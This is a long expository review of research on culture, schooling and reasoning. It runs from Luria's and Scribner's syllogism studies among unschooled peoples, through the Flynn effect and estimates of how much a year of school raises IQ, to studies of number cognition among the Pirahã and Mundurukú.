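Cole accepted Luria's observations but doubted his interpretation of them. In his foreword to Luria's *Cognitive Development*, he suggests that the villagers who had changed had begun to apply a way of thinking they already had to a new sort of problem, rather than acquiring a new way of thinking. Luria's data fit both accounts, because he compared groups of people and seldom compared different versions of the same problem.

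### Kpelle farmers in Liberia

Cole first went to Liberia in 1964 to find out why children of the Kpelle, a mostly rice-farming people, did badly at mathematics in new American-style schools. He and John Gay assumed that people become skilled at what they do often. They found that Kpelle adults estimated volumes of rice more accurately than educated Americans but had no comparable system for some other kinds of measurement, which a general weakness with quantities could not explain.

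Between 1966 and 1969, Cole, Gay and their colleagues tried Luria's tasks with the Kpelle of Liberia. Cole says the results for classification and syllogisms matched Luria's "to an astonishing degree", although Liberia had not gone through Soviet collectivization. One man grouped a fishing net with pepper, okra, peanuts and a cooking pot, because the net catches the fish that goes in the pot with the rest. Another was told that Spider and black deer always eat together and that Spider is eating. Asked whether the deer was eating, he described how deer spend the day in the forest.

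Patricia Greenfield had also found that when she asked Wolof children in Senegal to sort pictures or objects several times, schoolchildren changed the basis of their sorting more often than unschooled children. Being able to see the same things in several ways is part of abstract thought. But someone who has already sorted the pictures sensibly may not see why a stranger wants them sorted another way.

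To find out which explanation was right, Cole's group changed the materials and instructions. On many tasks, though not all, small changes greatly affected how well people did. By the developmental theories of the time, the same farmer would have been at several stages at once. The group concluded that cultures differ mainly in when people use a way of thinking, and less in whether they have it.

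Sylvia Scribner, who worked with Cole, looked more closely at the syllogisms by asking people to explain their answers. This matters because a yes or no can be right for the wrong reason. A farmer who says that cotton will not grow in England may have followed the argument, or he may just know a lot about cotton. Scribner called an explanation "theoretic" if it referred to the premises and "empiric" if it referred to what the person knew or believed. Counihan gives her figures, which come to these rounded shares:

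| Kind of explanation | Villagers (Kpelle) | Students (Kpelle) | Students (American) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | 22% | 75% | 82% |
| Empiric | 68% | 22% | 3% |
| Other | 10% | 3% | 15% |

The Kpelle students were much closer to American students than to other Kpelle, so whatever caused the difference was not Kpelle culture in general.

Scribner also found that when unschooled people reasoned from the premises, they reasoned validly. Their difficulty was in accepting the premises as the basis for reasoning. A few villagers always used the premises and a few never did, but most used them for some problems and not for others.

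### A kind of talk learned at school

Scribner's explanation was that a logic problem is a kind of discourse with its own conventions, like a riddle or a story. These conventions would be strange in ordinary conversation. The speaker does not vouch for the premises and may know they are false. The listener must accept them anyway, add nothing to them, and answer a question whose answer the speaker already knows. Schoolchildren meet this kind of talk every day, in arithmetic problems for example, and soon learn not to ask whether the details are true.

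In one of Scribner's problems, all Kpelle men are rice farmers and Mr Smith is not a rice farmer. A villager who was asked whether Mr Smith is a Kpelle man replied that he had never seen him. He said he could answer if he knew Mr Smith in person, but he did not know him and so could not answer. This reply is itself a conditional argument about what a person needs to testify honestly. The villager treated the question as a request for information, and on that understanding his answer was a good one.

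If people learn the conventions at school, they may later lose the habit of using them. Counihan reports that Scribner's villagers who had left school more than ten years earlier answered more like people who had never attended. In Soviet Kirghizia, Peeter Tulviste asked a 26-year-old with ten years of schooling whether Asan, who plays his instrument every morning, had played it the day before. The man replied, "How should I know?" Tulviste found that people with more education gave more correct answers, but some educated people were almost indistinguishable from the unschooled. These findings fit Scribner's account, although a trained skill could also fade without practice.

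Counihan interviewed 29 Xhosa speakers in a small town on the South African coast. Six had no schooling, thirteen had four to ten years, and ten had finished high school. A schoolgirl called Thembakazi, who was finishing her education, usually reasoned from the premises, even when one of them was that snow was black. But when a problem concerned a girl who needed the taxi fare to visit her boyfriend in East London, she insisted that the girl would borrow the money. Her grandmother was sitting in the room, and Counihan later learned that the family had been arguing about such trips. Thembakazi could follow the conventions of a logic problem, but this time she was apparently responding to the family argument instead.

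The wording of the premises mattered too. The six people without schooling reasoned from the premises in 30 per cent of their answers to problems that began with "all", such as "all the women in Markia are married". They did so in 50 per cent of their answers to problems with "if", such as "if Thembi wants to see her boyfriend, then she goes to East London". For high-school graduates, the figures were 73 and 85 per cent. Counihan argues that in everyday speech, people usually use "all" to report how things happen to be, which a listener can reasonably doubt, and often use "if" to state a rule that a listener can apply. The percentages for people without schooling are based on only 23 and 18 answers, but they suggest that part of the difficulty comes from how people understand particular words.

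### The Vai: literacy without school

Luria's and Scribner's schooled groups could also read, so either school or literacy might have changed how they handled the problems. Some scholars had argued that writing itself made logical thought possible. To separate the effects of school and literacy, a researcher needs people who can read but have never been to school.

The Vai of north-western Liberia include many such people. *Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) describes research among the Vai, who had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier. Between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men could read and write the script. They learned it from one another, without professional teachers. Other Vai had learned to read English at school, and many could not read at all. In most other respects the Vai lived much like their neighbours, and learning the script did not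 involve learning many new facts.

Scribner and Cole first gave more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and verbal reasoning tasks that earlier researchers had thought especially sensitive to literacy. People with more years of schooling did better, but people who could read only the Vai script did no better than people who could not read. Kurvers (2017), in *From context to text*, reports results for the syllogisms from Scribner and Cole's 1981 book, *The Psychology of Literacy*. In the first experiment, the share of answers that used the premises was 27 per cent for people who could not read, 29 per cent for readers of Vai script, and 50 per cent for people who had been to school.

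Scribner and Cole then tested whether literacy at least helps people think about language. They asked people to explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, define words, reason from a syllogism, and distinguish the name of a thing from the thing. Vai readers were slightly better at some of these tasks, such as explaining grammatical errors, but not others. People who did well at one task also didn't tend to do well at the rest, which would be surprising if literacy had given people a single new ability to analyse language.

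After a year with few results, the researchers instead watched what Vai people did with the script and designed tasks that needed the same skills. People most often used it to write letters, between one and forty a month. They also recorded gifts at funerals and kept business accounts, and a few wrote family histories or diaries. A good letter has to make sense to somebody who is not there, and one farmer explained that the writer must first tell the reader what the letter is about.

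So Scribner and Cole taught people a simple board game in which two players race counters across coloured stripes. They asked each person to explain the game to someone who had never seen it, once face to face and once in a dictated letter. Vai readers gave far more of the necessary information than non-readers in both versions. The readers also usually began by saying what kind of game it was, just as they began their letters.

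The other main test was based on what makes the script hard to read. Each character stands for a syllable, writers leave no spaces between words, and the script does not mark tone, which can change the meaning of a Vai word. Readers therefore say strings of syllables aloud in different ways until they recognise words. When Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences broken into syllables, advanced readers of the script understood them better than everyone else, including less practised readers. Readers had no advantage when the pauses came between whole words.

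Some Vai also learned to read Arabic, largely by memorising the Qur'an. In the 1981 book, Scribner and Cole linked this literacy to another narrow skill, remembering a list that grows by one item at a time. Schooling had wider effects, especially on how well people explained their answers. But no kind of learning had an all-or-nothing effect, and some people who could not read scored highly on every task.

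This is strong evidence that reading and writing do not by themselves make people reason from unfamiliar premises, but it does not rule out an effect of particular kinds of writing. Hardly any Vai used their script for textbooks, proofs or written arguments, and Scribner and Cole expected that people who regularly analysed texts would become better at analysis. The study is weaker evidence about school than about literacy, because children were not randomly assigned to school and the families who sent them may have differed in other ways.

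Scribner and Cole found that only schooled people performed consistently across the tasks that American researchers used to measure abstraction, verbal reasoning and awareness of language. If schooling makes such skills rise and fall together, it might account for some of the general factor that Warne and Burningham found in non-Western samples, which included many children who were probably at school. Scribner and Cole used too few tasks to show this, but their result is a reason not to assume that people who had never been to school would show the same pattern.

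### Pretending, and the distant planet

If unschooled people can reason from premises but do not see that a problem calls for it, the right setting should prompt them to do so. Researchers first tried this with young children. Hawkins, Pea and colleagues (1984), in *Merds That Laugh Don't Like Mushrooms*, gave 24 problems to forty children aged four and five at private schools in Manhattan. A third of the problems were about invented creatures such as bangas and merds, a third agreed with what children know, and a third contradicted it, for example by stating that everything that can fly has wheels.

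All the children were told to pretend the stories were true. On average they got 5.8 of the eight fantasy problems right, but only 1.0 of the eight that contradicted what they knew. Guessing would have given them about four, so they were answering those problems from what they knew about birds.

The order of the problems made a surprising difference. Ten children began with the fantasy problems, got an average of 7.5 of the eight right, and used the premises to explain 52 of their 80 answers. No child in the other three groups gave more than three such explanations across all 24 problems. Starting with creatures they knew nothing about seems to have shown the children that they were meant to reason from the premises. The effect did not carry over very far, because the same ten children still averaged only 1.6 correct answers on the eight contradictory problems.

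Those children had at least been to nursery school. In *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts*, Dias, Roazzi and colleagues (2005) gave make-believe problems to middle-class five-year-olds who attended school in England and Brazil, and to poor Brazilian five-year-olds who had never been to school. According to the paper's subtitle, the make-believe setting eliminated the differences between children with and without schooling.

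In the distant-planet experiment, *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris tested the idea on adults. Some problems contained a premise the adults could not have known about, and others contained one that contradicted their everyday experience. The second kind is harder because the person has to set aside something he knows, and the Manhattan children failed at it. Mentioning a distant planet was enough to get the adults to reason from both kinds of premise.

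People with limited schooling also showed the usual empirical bias when the problems were not set on another planet, so a little schooling had not removed it. This makes it harder to attribute the perfect scores of Luria's young activists to a short course alone, and more likely that their work, or the kind of people they were, also helped.

The result favours the weakest meaning of cultural scaffolding, in which culture affects when people use an ability they already have. The planet setting removes the listener's doubts about the premises, which could be seen as testing something simpler than the original problem. But Luria's own first reason for the villagers' failures was that they doubted the premises, so if removing that doubt is enough, the villagers could already make the inference.

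### When the Moon does not help

Kurvers's results are hard to reconcile with such a simple account. In a study published in 2002, she tested 25 adults in the Netherlands who could not read, 24 with about four years of primary school, and 23 kindergarten children. All came from Turkish, Somali or Berber-speaking families. In one of her problems, all the stones on the Moon are blue, and in another, all the people on Mars have three heads.

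Adults who could not read based 19 per cent of their explanations on the premises, compared with 67 per cent for adults who could read and 33 per cent for the children. Setting a problem on the Moon did not help, and the gap between the two groups of adults on that problem was among the largest. Some people objected that there are no stones on the Moon, and others that they had never been there. Putting a syllogism inside a story helped the children but not the adults who could not read.

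The difference probably comes from the instruction. The distant-planet experiment explicitly told people how to treat the premises, while a problem that only mentions the Moon leaves them free to argue about the Moon instead of reasoning from the premises. One of Kurvers's participants asked, "Should I give my opinion, or react on your words?" Someone who asks this already understands that there are two ways to answer and only needs to know which one the interviewer wants.

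However, Kurvers describes an experiment in which distrust of strange premises cannot have been the main obstacle. The experimenter showed three red boxes, each with a ping-pong ball inside, to people who could not read, then closed and hid the boxes. When the experimenter brought one back and asked what was in it, 69 per cent answered correctly. In the spoken version, the experimenter told them about having three brothers who all lived in Rotterdam, one of whom was Jan. Only 25 per cent could say where Jan lived. One man, Lahcen, complained that the experimenter had told him where the brothers lived, but not where Jan lived.

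People have little reason to doubt where a stranger's brothers live, so the difficulty seems to have been in joining one spoken sentence to another, which they didn't need to do when they could see the boxes. Kurvers thinks that people who cannot read usually check each statement separately against the world, while readers first relate the statements to one another. In her study, people who used the premises more also tended to do better on other tasks about language, such as dividing a sentence into words (a correlation of 0.77). Use of the premises had a correlation of 0.39 with scores on Raven's matrices, a nonverbal puzzle test that psychologists often use to measure fluid ability. Those scores predicted nothing further once she took the language tasks into account, but this result is weak because only 34 people had taken the Raven test.

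This evidence partly supports the stronger claim that culture trains a skill. People may need practice to treat sentences as things to compare, even if they can draw the conclusion once they do. Kurvers cannot determine whether reading or schooling provides this practice, because her readers had learned to read at school. The Vai results suggest that schooling is more likely. Neither result supports the strongest claim, that people without schooling lack the ability, because some people in every unschooled group reasoned from the premises without help.

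### Repeating Luria

The difference Luria found in syllogisms has turned up repeatedly. These are the shares of answers that relied on the premises, except in Luria's row, which gives the share of people who solved the unfamiliar problems without a prompt:

| Study | No schooling | Some schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Luria, Central Asia | 13% | 100% |
| Scribner, Liberia (Kpelle) | 22% | 75% |
| Scribner and Cole, Liberia (Vai) | 27% | 50% |
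| Kurvers, Netherlands | 19% | 67% |
| Counihan, South Africa | 30% | 66–73% |

The unschooled groups had similar scores despite their very different lives. Scores varied much more among the schooled groups, and none of the later ones came near the perfect score of Luria's schooled group. Cole also points out that the content of a problem affects how well even highly educated people reason, so schooling reduces empirical bias but doesn't remove it.

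Luria decided against repeating his study forty years later because he thought education would have made the differences disappear. Janna Glozman's *A reproduction of Luria's expedition* (2018) describes a later attempt in the north of Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East. Psychologists gave Luria's classification tasks and other tests to thirty indigenous people, some nomadic herders and others living in regional centres. All had been to primary school, but the two groups still differed on some of the neuropsychological tests. Glozman concludes that living conditions matter as much as literacy. However, the study included no unschooled people, so it cannot show how much schooling matters, and thirty people are too few to establish how much living conditions matter.

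Luria's claim about visual illusions has held up less well. He reported that educated people saw far more illusions than illiterate people, and he reportedly sent Vygotsky a telegram saying that the Uzbeks had none. In *Do illiterates have illusions?*, Arunkumar, van Paridon and colleagues (2021) tested the claim on 161 adults in Chennai, India, ranging from people who could not read at all to those with at least ten years of schooling. The researchers showed participants 22 illusions, including the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. For most of the illusions, they also showed a control picture without the misleading parts.

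The control pictures matter because most people answer illusions incorrectly. Someone who is confused by the test and presses buttons at random will say the lines are equal about half the time, and so will seem to resist the illusion. But that person will also do badly on the controls, which contain no illusion. Arunkumar and colleagues found that people who read better were somewhat more accurate overall, but found no good evidence that literacy changed how people saw the illusions. Luria had no such controls, so he could have mistaken confusion or suspicion for a difference in perception.

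The study included no reasoning problems, so it is not direct evidence against his work on syllogisms. Its participants also lived in a large city, among the straight walls and square corners that some psychologists think make people susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion. The villagers of 1931 might still have seen the drawings differently, although Koffka, who was there, did not think so.

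## From 1984: what a year of school does to test scores

In 1984, James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, reported that Americans' average IQ had risen by nearly fourteen points between 1932 and 1978. Few people had noticed, because publishers keep resetting the scale. They give each new edition of a test to a new sample of people and set that sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average) at 15. Flynn collected studies in which the same people took an old edition and a new one. They scored higher on the old one, because on it they were compared with an earlier sample that had done worse.

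Psychologists now call this rise the Flynn effect. Flynn and Dickens (2001), in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, put it at 9 to 20 points a generation in many countries. That is too fast for genetic change to explain. After 1950, people in countries such as Britain and the United States gained little or nothing on tests close to school lessons, such as reading and arithmetic, but they gained a great deal on tests that involve finding the missing piece of a pattern, making a design from blocks, or saying what two words have in common.

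Arithmetic should have improved most if schools had simply taught more of the same material, but it didn't. Flynn came to think that people had instead learned new habits of mind, as he explained in *What Is Intelligence?* Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The test gives marks for saying that both are mammals. Rakmat, who would not separate the log from the saw, would have lost marks on this question too. Flynn argued that over the twentieth century people became used to classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases, and he used Luria's interviews to show how people had thought before.

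Flynn and Dickens tentatively suggested several causes besides school: smaller families in which parents took children's questions more seriously, jobs that required more initiative, and more demanding hobbies. The explanation fits the pattern of gains, but that pattern is most of the evidence for it, and rising averages cannot show which of these changes mattered.

In some countries the scores have since fallen. Norway tests young men for military service, and Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, report that the average began to decline with men born after 1975. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) shows that the rise, the turning point and the fall all appear in full when brothers are compared, so the cause must be something that changed within families. Less able parents having more children, which some people had blamed,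 cannot explain the decline, because that would lower the national average without making younger brothers score worse than older ones.

Scores have not declined everywhere. In German-speaking countries, scores on one well-known pattern test stalled between 2001 and 2011 and then rose again. A 2019 post about the reversals on the blog Conversable Economist also raises the possibility that large losses in formal reasoning go with gains in concrete reasoning. If abstract reasoning is partly a habit that people pick up from those around them, a later generation could lose some of it.

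### Whether the gains are real

A higher score doesn't always mean more ability. Suppose three parts of a test depend equally on reasoning, and over twenty years the average rises by 2 points on two of them and by 8 on the third. Better reasoning could explain 2 points on each part. The other 6 points on the third part need another explanation, perhaps that magazines started printing that kind of puzzle. A test is measurement invariant if people with the same ability can expect the same score on each part, regardless of when they were born.

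Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked five tests, including the Dutch version of a standard adult IQ test between 1967 and 1999. None of the comparisons supported treating the gains simply as gains in the abilities the tests are meant to measure. The bias affected only some parts of the tests, so the result does not show that the whole rise is an illusion, but we cannot read a 15-point gain as 15 points of extra general ability.

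Critics also argue that if g had risen, scores should have risen most on the tests with the highest loadings on g. Dickens (2007), in *What is g?*, reviews conflicting results on this. Some researchers found a strong match between loadings and gains, while others found a weak match, none, or the reverse. He argues that even real gains need not match the loadings. In his example, if basketball games became twice as long and substituted players could not return, coaches would add endurance training. Players' endurance would then improve far more than their shooting, whichever skill had best distinguished good players from bad ones before. They would still be better players, particularly under the new rules.

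This seems right, since a change that affects everybody does not have to follow the g loadings. The gains did not match g, which shows that they were uneven, but they could still have value.

### How both genes and environment can have large effects

The Flynn effect seemed to conflict with studies of twins. If genes account for 75 per cent of the variance in IQ, the environment accounts for the other 25 per cent, or a standard deviation of 7.5 points. To raise the average IQ by 20 points, the average environment would have to improve by 20/7.5, or about 2.7 standard deviations. That would make an ordinary home better than over 99 per cent of homes a generation earlier, or put it in the top tenth of one per cent by Flynn's own calculation, and such a large improvement is not believable.

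Flynn and Dickens's 2001 model resolves this by letting ability affect the environment. A child who is slightly tall and quick enjoys basketball, plays more, improves, and gets onto a team with a coach. Similarly, a child who finds school slightly easy reads more and moves into a higher class. Much of the improvement comes through practice and teaching, but twin researchers credit the whole result to genes because identical twins tend to end up in similar surroundings even when different families raise them.

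Some invented numbers show why this helps. Suppose a person's score each year, measured in points above or below average, is the sum of a fixed genetic advantage, that year's luck with teachers and friends, and 0.7 times last year's score. The last part represents the better surroundings that ability brings. A genetic advantage of 3 points raises the score by 3 points in the first year, 5.1 in the second, and eventually 10. A single lucky year worth 3 points raises it by 3 points that year, 2.1 the next, then 1.5, shrinking towards zero. Genes have large effects because, unlike most luck, they persist from year to year.

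A change in the whole society also persists. In this example, surroundings that are 6 points better every year eventually raise everyone's score by 20 points. If heritability is 75 per cent and each year's luck is independent of the last, 6 points is about 1.1 standard deviations of a year's luck, which is a large but believable improvement. Flynn and Dickens add a "social multiplier", in which people expect more from one another as they improve, and this raises the average again.

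The calculation depends on how strongly ability affects surroundings, and critics objected that Dickens and Flynn had offered no evidence that this link is strong or grows with age. *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn* (2016) replies that heritability increases as people grow up, as it would if they increasingly chose their own surroundings. This evidence is indirect, because the increase could have other explanations. The model shows that high heritability is compatible with a large cultural effect, but it doesn't show that culture produced the gains.

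Dickens later extended the model to many abilities. People who are good at any one mental skill are more likely to get into college or a demanding job, where they practise all the others, so the skills become correlated even if they share no biological cause. This resembles mutualism, except that one skill improves another through a person's surroundings instead of inside the mind.

### Three ways to isolate the effect of school

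People who stay at school longer have higher IQs, but this may be partly because people with higher IQs tend to stay longer. Researchers cannot keep children out of school at random, so they look for situations where the amount of schooling children get is close to random.

The simplest method is to test people before they differ in schooling and again afterwards. If two children had the same score at 11 and one later spent two more years in education, a difference between their adult scores may be due to those years, or to whatever made that child stay, such as ambition or richer parents. A single childhood test is also an imperfect measure, so the child who stayed may have been more able than the score showed.

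Another method uses changes in the law. Britain raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, and *The causal effects of education on adult health, mortality and income* compares the last year group that could leave at 15 with the first that had to stay until 16. Parents could not have planned for the change when they conceived their children, so the two groups should be much alike in other ways, apart from gradual changes over time.

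Most pupils would have stayed on anyway, so researchers have to work out the effect on those who would not. Suppose, in round numbers, that a reform makes one boy in five stay for an extra year and does not affect the other four. Average schooling rises by 0.2 years. If average IQ rises by 0.74 points, the whole rise must come from the boys the reform kept in school, who therefore gained 3.7 points on average (0.74/0.2). Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, and the reform is the instrument.

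The figure of 3.7 matches an estimate in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, which Brinch and Galloway based on a Norwegian reform. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, with municipalities making the change at different times. They used the military test scores of 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958, and compared the change in scores where the reform had just begun with the change over the same years where it had not. On average, the reform added 0.163 years of schooling and 0.603 IQ points, which gives 3.69 points per year of schooling, with a margin of error from about 1.9 to 5.5.

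They also repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened two years earlier or two years later than it did. Neither imaginary reform had a clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result came from different trends in scores between municipalities. Scores rose by about 1.6 points over the birth years they studied, and they attribute over a third of that to the reform. This is rare direct evidence of one cause of the Flynn effect.

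The estimate of 3.7 points per year of school rests on a weak assumption, that the reform changed only how long boys stayed at school. The reform also replaced a mixture of academic and practical courses with one academic curriculum, so some boys who would have stayed anyway got different lessons. If those lessons raised their scores, the calculation wrongly counts their gains as an effect of extra time at school. The evidence that the reform raised scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that a year of school raises them by 3.7 points.

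The last method uses the cut-off date for starting school. Two children born a day apart can be in different grades, so one has had a year more of school at the same age. Researchers plot scores against age within each grade, extend the trends to the cut-off date and measure the jump between them. In 1989, Sorel Cahan and Nora Cohen applied this method to more than 12,000 children in Israel, aged about 10 to 12. A year of school improved scores on all twelve of their tests, by about twice as much as a year of age.

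### The size of the effect

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets, covering 615,812 people. They converted each estimate to the number of IQ points that go with one extra year of education:

| Method | Estimates | Average age at later test | Points per year | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing for an earlier test | 26 | 63 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
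| Change in the law | 30 | 48 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Cut-off date for starting school | 86 | 10 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The correction adjusts for the possibility that researchers publish small studies only when the results are impressive. It uses how results change with precision to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Other checks found little sign of such bias. Among the studies of changes in the law, the unpublished estimates were larger than the published ones, at 3.5 points against 1.6.

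Most of the disagreement is between the cut-off studies and the rest. Part of the reason is probably that the cut-off studies test children while they are still at school. These studies also used many tests of school subjects, such as reading and arithmetic, on which a year of school added 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on other tests. Even 3.8 points is much more than the other methods found. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no cut-off study that had followed the children into adulthood. Estimates from single studies vary even more, from 1 to 10.8 points according to *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*.

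A year of school raised scores on fluid tests as well as crystallised ones. If school only added knowledge, only the crystallised scores should have risen. In the cut-off studies, a year of school added 5.4 points on crystallised tests and 5.1 on fluid ones. In the studies of changes in the law, it added 1.0 on crystallised tests and 2.3 on fluid ones, though the 1.0 could easily be chance. The difference between crystallised and fluid gains was not statistically significant in either set of studies. These results are weaker evidence about abstract reasoning in particular, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also counted tests of memory and speed as fluid.

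The effects also last. In the studies that adjusted for an earlier test score, the gain from a year of education was about 2.2 points at age 18 and 0.5 at 83. In the studies of changes in the law, it was 1.7 points at 18 and 2.4 at 71, with no clear trend. Gains from preschool programmes, however, have tended to fade by early adulthood. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that extra schooling may lead to more complicated work, which keeps the skills in use. Flynn and Dickens's model would predict this, since it assumes that an advantage lasts only if something in a person's surroundings sustains it.

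People tested in their seventies had not just been told in a classroom how to approach a puzzle, so a one-line hint could not have this effect. These results therefore favour the claim that culture trains an ability over the weaker claim that it only affects when people use one. Part of what lasts may still be confidence and patience with tests.

### What school improves

Most of the studies in that review used separate tests and did not estimate g, so they cannot show whether school improves one general ability or several particular ones. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied this question in 1,091 people born in 1936, nearly all of whom had taken an intelligence test at school in Scotland at age 11. At about 70, they took ten tests, including the one they had taken as children.

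The researchers compared three models, all of which adjusted for the test score at age 11. In the first, education raises g, which raises scores on every test. A test with a g loading of 0.8 should then gain twice as much as one with a loading of 0.4, because education affects scores only through g. In the second, education raises g and also directly raises scores on some tests. In the third, education directly raises scores on particular tests but does not affect g, so the gains can follow any pattern.

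The model with only direct effects fitted best. Education improved scores on seven of the ten tests, most of all on a test of remembering stories. It did not reliably improve scores on the other three, which tested remembering positions in space, repeating digits backwards, and putting letters and numbers in order. These results held across several variations of the models. The researchers also cite a 2013 review which found that the Flynn effect was larger on tests with lower g loadings, so school and the Flynn effect may both raise scores unevenly.

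However, one of the seven tests on which scores improved was a pattern puzzle of the kind psychologists use to measure abstract reasoning. School can therefore improve abstract reasoning without improving g. The usual summary, that education raises "specific skills", can make those skills sound trivial.

The evidence for the best model is also limited. All three models fitted well, and the difference between them was small, though unlikely to be due to chance. The participants had very similar amounts of education, averaging 10.7 years with a standard deviation of 1.1. Jobs and ageing could have affected some skills more than others in the almost sixty years since the first test. Because there was only one childhood test, the researchers could not measure how much each person's g had changed. Ritchie and colleagues accept that education might have general effects earlier in life that later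 disappear, or that learning to read and count in the first years of school might have such effects.

Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied a younger group of 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11. Using cut-off dates, they found that a year of school added 0.22 standard deviations to crystallised ability, or about 3.3 IQ points. It added 0.14, or about 2.1 points, to both fluid ability and working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. A year of school had about half the effect of a year of age on fluid ability and about twice the effect on working memory, although the working memory result comes from one task.

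They then combined the tests into a score for g, and school raised that too, by 0.136 standard deviations. This is consistent with the Scottish result, because the score is a weighted sum of the test scores and rises when they rise, whether school improved one general ability or several separate skills. To tell which had happened, they would have had to check whether the gains were proportional to the tests' loadings on g, as the Scottish study did.

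Judd and colleagues were more interested in whether school helps some children more than others. They used a polygenic score, which adds up many small genetic differences that are associated with doing well on mental tests and in education. Children with high and low polygenic scores gained about the same from a year of school, as did children from richer and poorer families, so the differences between children stayed about the same. The study could not rule out very small differences in these gains, which might add up over many years.

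Better teaching may have a different effect from more teaching. *The genetic lottery goes to school* (2025) found that in Norwegian schools one standard deviation better than average, the link between pupils' polygenic scores and their reading results was about 6 per cent weaker after one year. If the effect were the same each year, which nobody has checked, it would come to 18 per cent over three years. Reading results also differ from reasoning scores, so the two studies can both be right.

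Recent results still need the same care, because children who get more schooling may differ from other children in other ways. Roden, Wattie and colleagues (2026), in *Assigned vs. observed relative age*, tested 583 German pupils in their second and third years of school. Children whose parents had enrolled them a year early did better on attention, speed and reasoning than children of the same age who had started on time and so had a year less of school. The gap was 0.66 standard deviations for attention and 1.26 for speed, equivalent to about 10 and 19 IQ points.

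Judging by the other studies, those gaps are far too large to be the effect of one year of school. Parents in Germany choose early entry after talking to kindergarten teachers, who recommend it when a child seems advanced. The early starters were probably ahead before they started, and the study has no earlier test to show by how much.

### Why this does not show what happens without school

A year of school adds 3.4 points on average across all the estimates that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob collected, but ten years would not necessarily add 34. They knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up, and they expected later years to add less. They also left out studies of schooling before the age of six. The changes in the law that they examined took effect at an average age of nearly 15. Everybody in those studies could already read, do sums and sit a test, so the difference between eight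 and nine years of school may be a poor guide to the difference between none and one.

Data from poorer countries provide only limited evidence of how schooling affects test scores. *Early-life stature, preschool cognitive development, schooling attainment, and cognitive functioning in adulthood* followed people from childhood in Brazil, Guatemala, the Philippines and South Africa. Adults who had reached a set level of schooling scored higher than those who had not, with gaps ranging from 9.3 points among South African men to 16.3 among Brazilian men. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for childhood IQ and early height, though other advantages could still explain part of it. The adults below the set level may also have had some schooling.

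A Norwegian boy who left school at 14 still lived among people who had been to school. He read newspapers, filled in forms and worked for employers who expected him to follow written instructions. If the social multiplier is real, he benefited from other people's schooling as well as his own. Comparing him with a boy who stayed until 16 doesn't measure that benefit, because both boys had it. Nobody in a village without a school gets it, so the full effect of schooling on a society could be much larger than the effect of a year on one pupil.

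Directly comparing the scores of schooled and unschooled people would not settle the question either, because the tests did not work the same way even for Dutch people tested one to three decades apart.

Studies of people who all went to school can miss what the first few years taught them. Among the Scots, who had all been to school, more education made no reliable difference to how well they repeated digits backwards at 70. Yet most of the children without good schooling whom Kroupin and colleagues tested could not repeat a list of words backwards at all. Age may account for some of the contrast. But if children learn to do this in their first few years of school and later years add nothing, it would be wrong to conclude from the Scottish data alone that school has no effect on this skill.

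## From 2004: skills that appear without school and skills that do not

The Scots who repeated digits backwards at 70 had all learned to count as children, so studying them cannot show what people can do without number words. In October 2004, *Science* published two papers on Amazonian peoples whose languages have very few number words.

In *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, Gordon laid out a row of batteries and asked each of seven Pirahã villagers to lay out the same number. They did well with up to two or three. With more batteries, they still got about three quarters of the rows right when his row ran alongside theirs. In harder versions, such as when his row pointed away from them, their accuracy fell to zero for the largest numbers.

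The villagers' average answer was almost exactly right, and the spread was about 15 per cent of the number shown, or a little over one battery when there were eight. College students who estimate numbers have about the same spread, so the villagers were evidently estimating too. Gordon concluded that their language limited what they could think.

In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues repeated the tests with fourteen Pirahã adults and reached a different conclusion. They worked on a flat table with spools of thread and rubber balloons, which were familiar to the Pirahã and easy to handle. When the spools stayed in view in an even row, people set out the right number of balloons in 54 of 56 trials. They were right in only 24 of 56 trials when an experimenter hid the spools behind a folder, and in 12 of 36 when the experimenter dropped the spools one by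 one into a cup. The researchers suspect that Gordon's villagers made more mistakes with rows in view because his batteries rolled about on an uneven surface.

A person without a word for nine can still match nine spools by putting a balloon beside each one, but only if they understand that eight or ten balloons would be wrong. So the Pirahã had the idea of an exact number, but no good way to remember one once the objects were out of sight.

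They seem to have no word even for "one". As the experimenters added spools one at a time, everyone used *hói* for a single spool. When the experimenters started with ten and took spools away, people used *hói* for as many as six, so it probably means something like "few".

*Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (Pica, Lemer and colleagues, 2004), the other paper in *Science*, described the Mundurukú, who have no words for numbers above five. It found that the Mundurukú could compare and add large numbers approximately but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five. According to American Scientist's *Can You Count Your Chickens?*, they judged a set of 50 dots as precisely as educated French speakers did, but had trouble with problems such as 5 minus 2.

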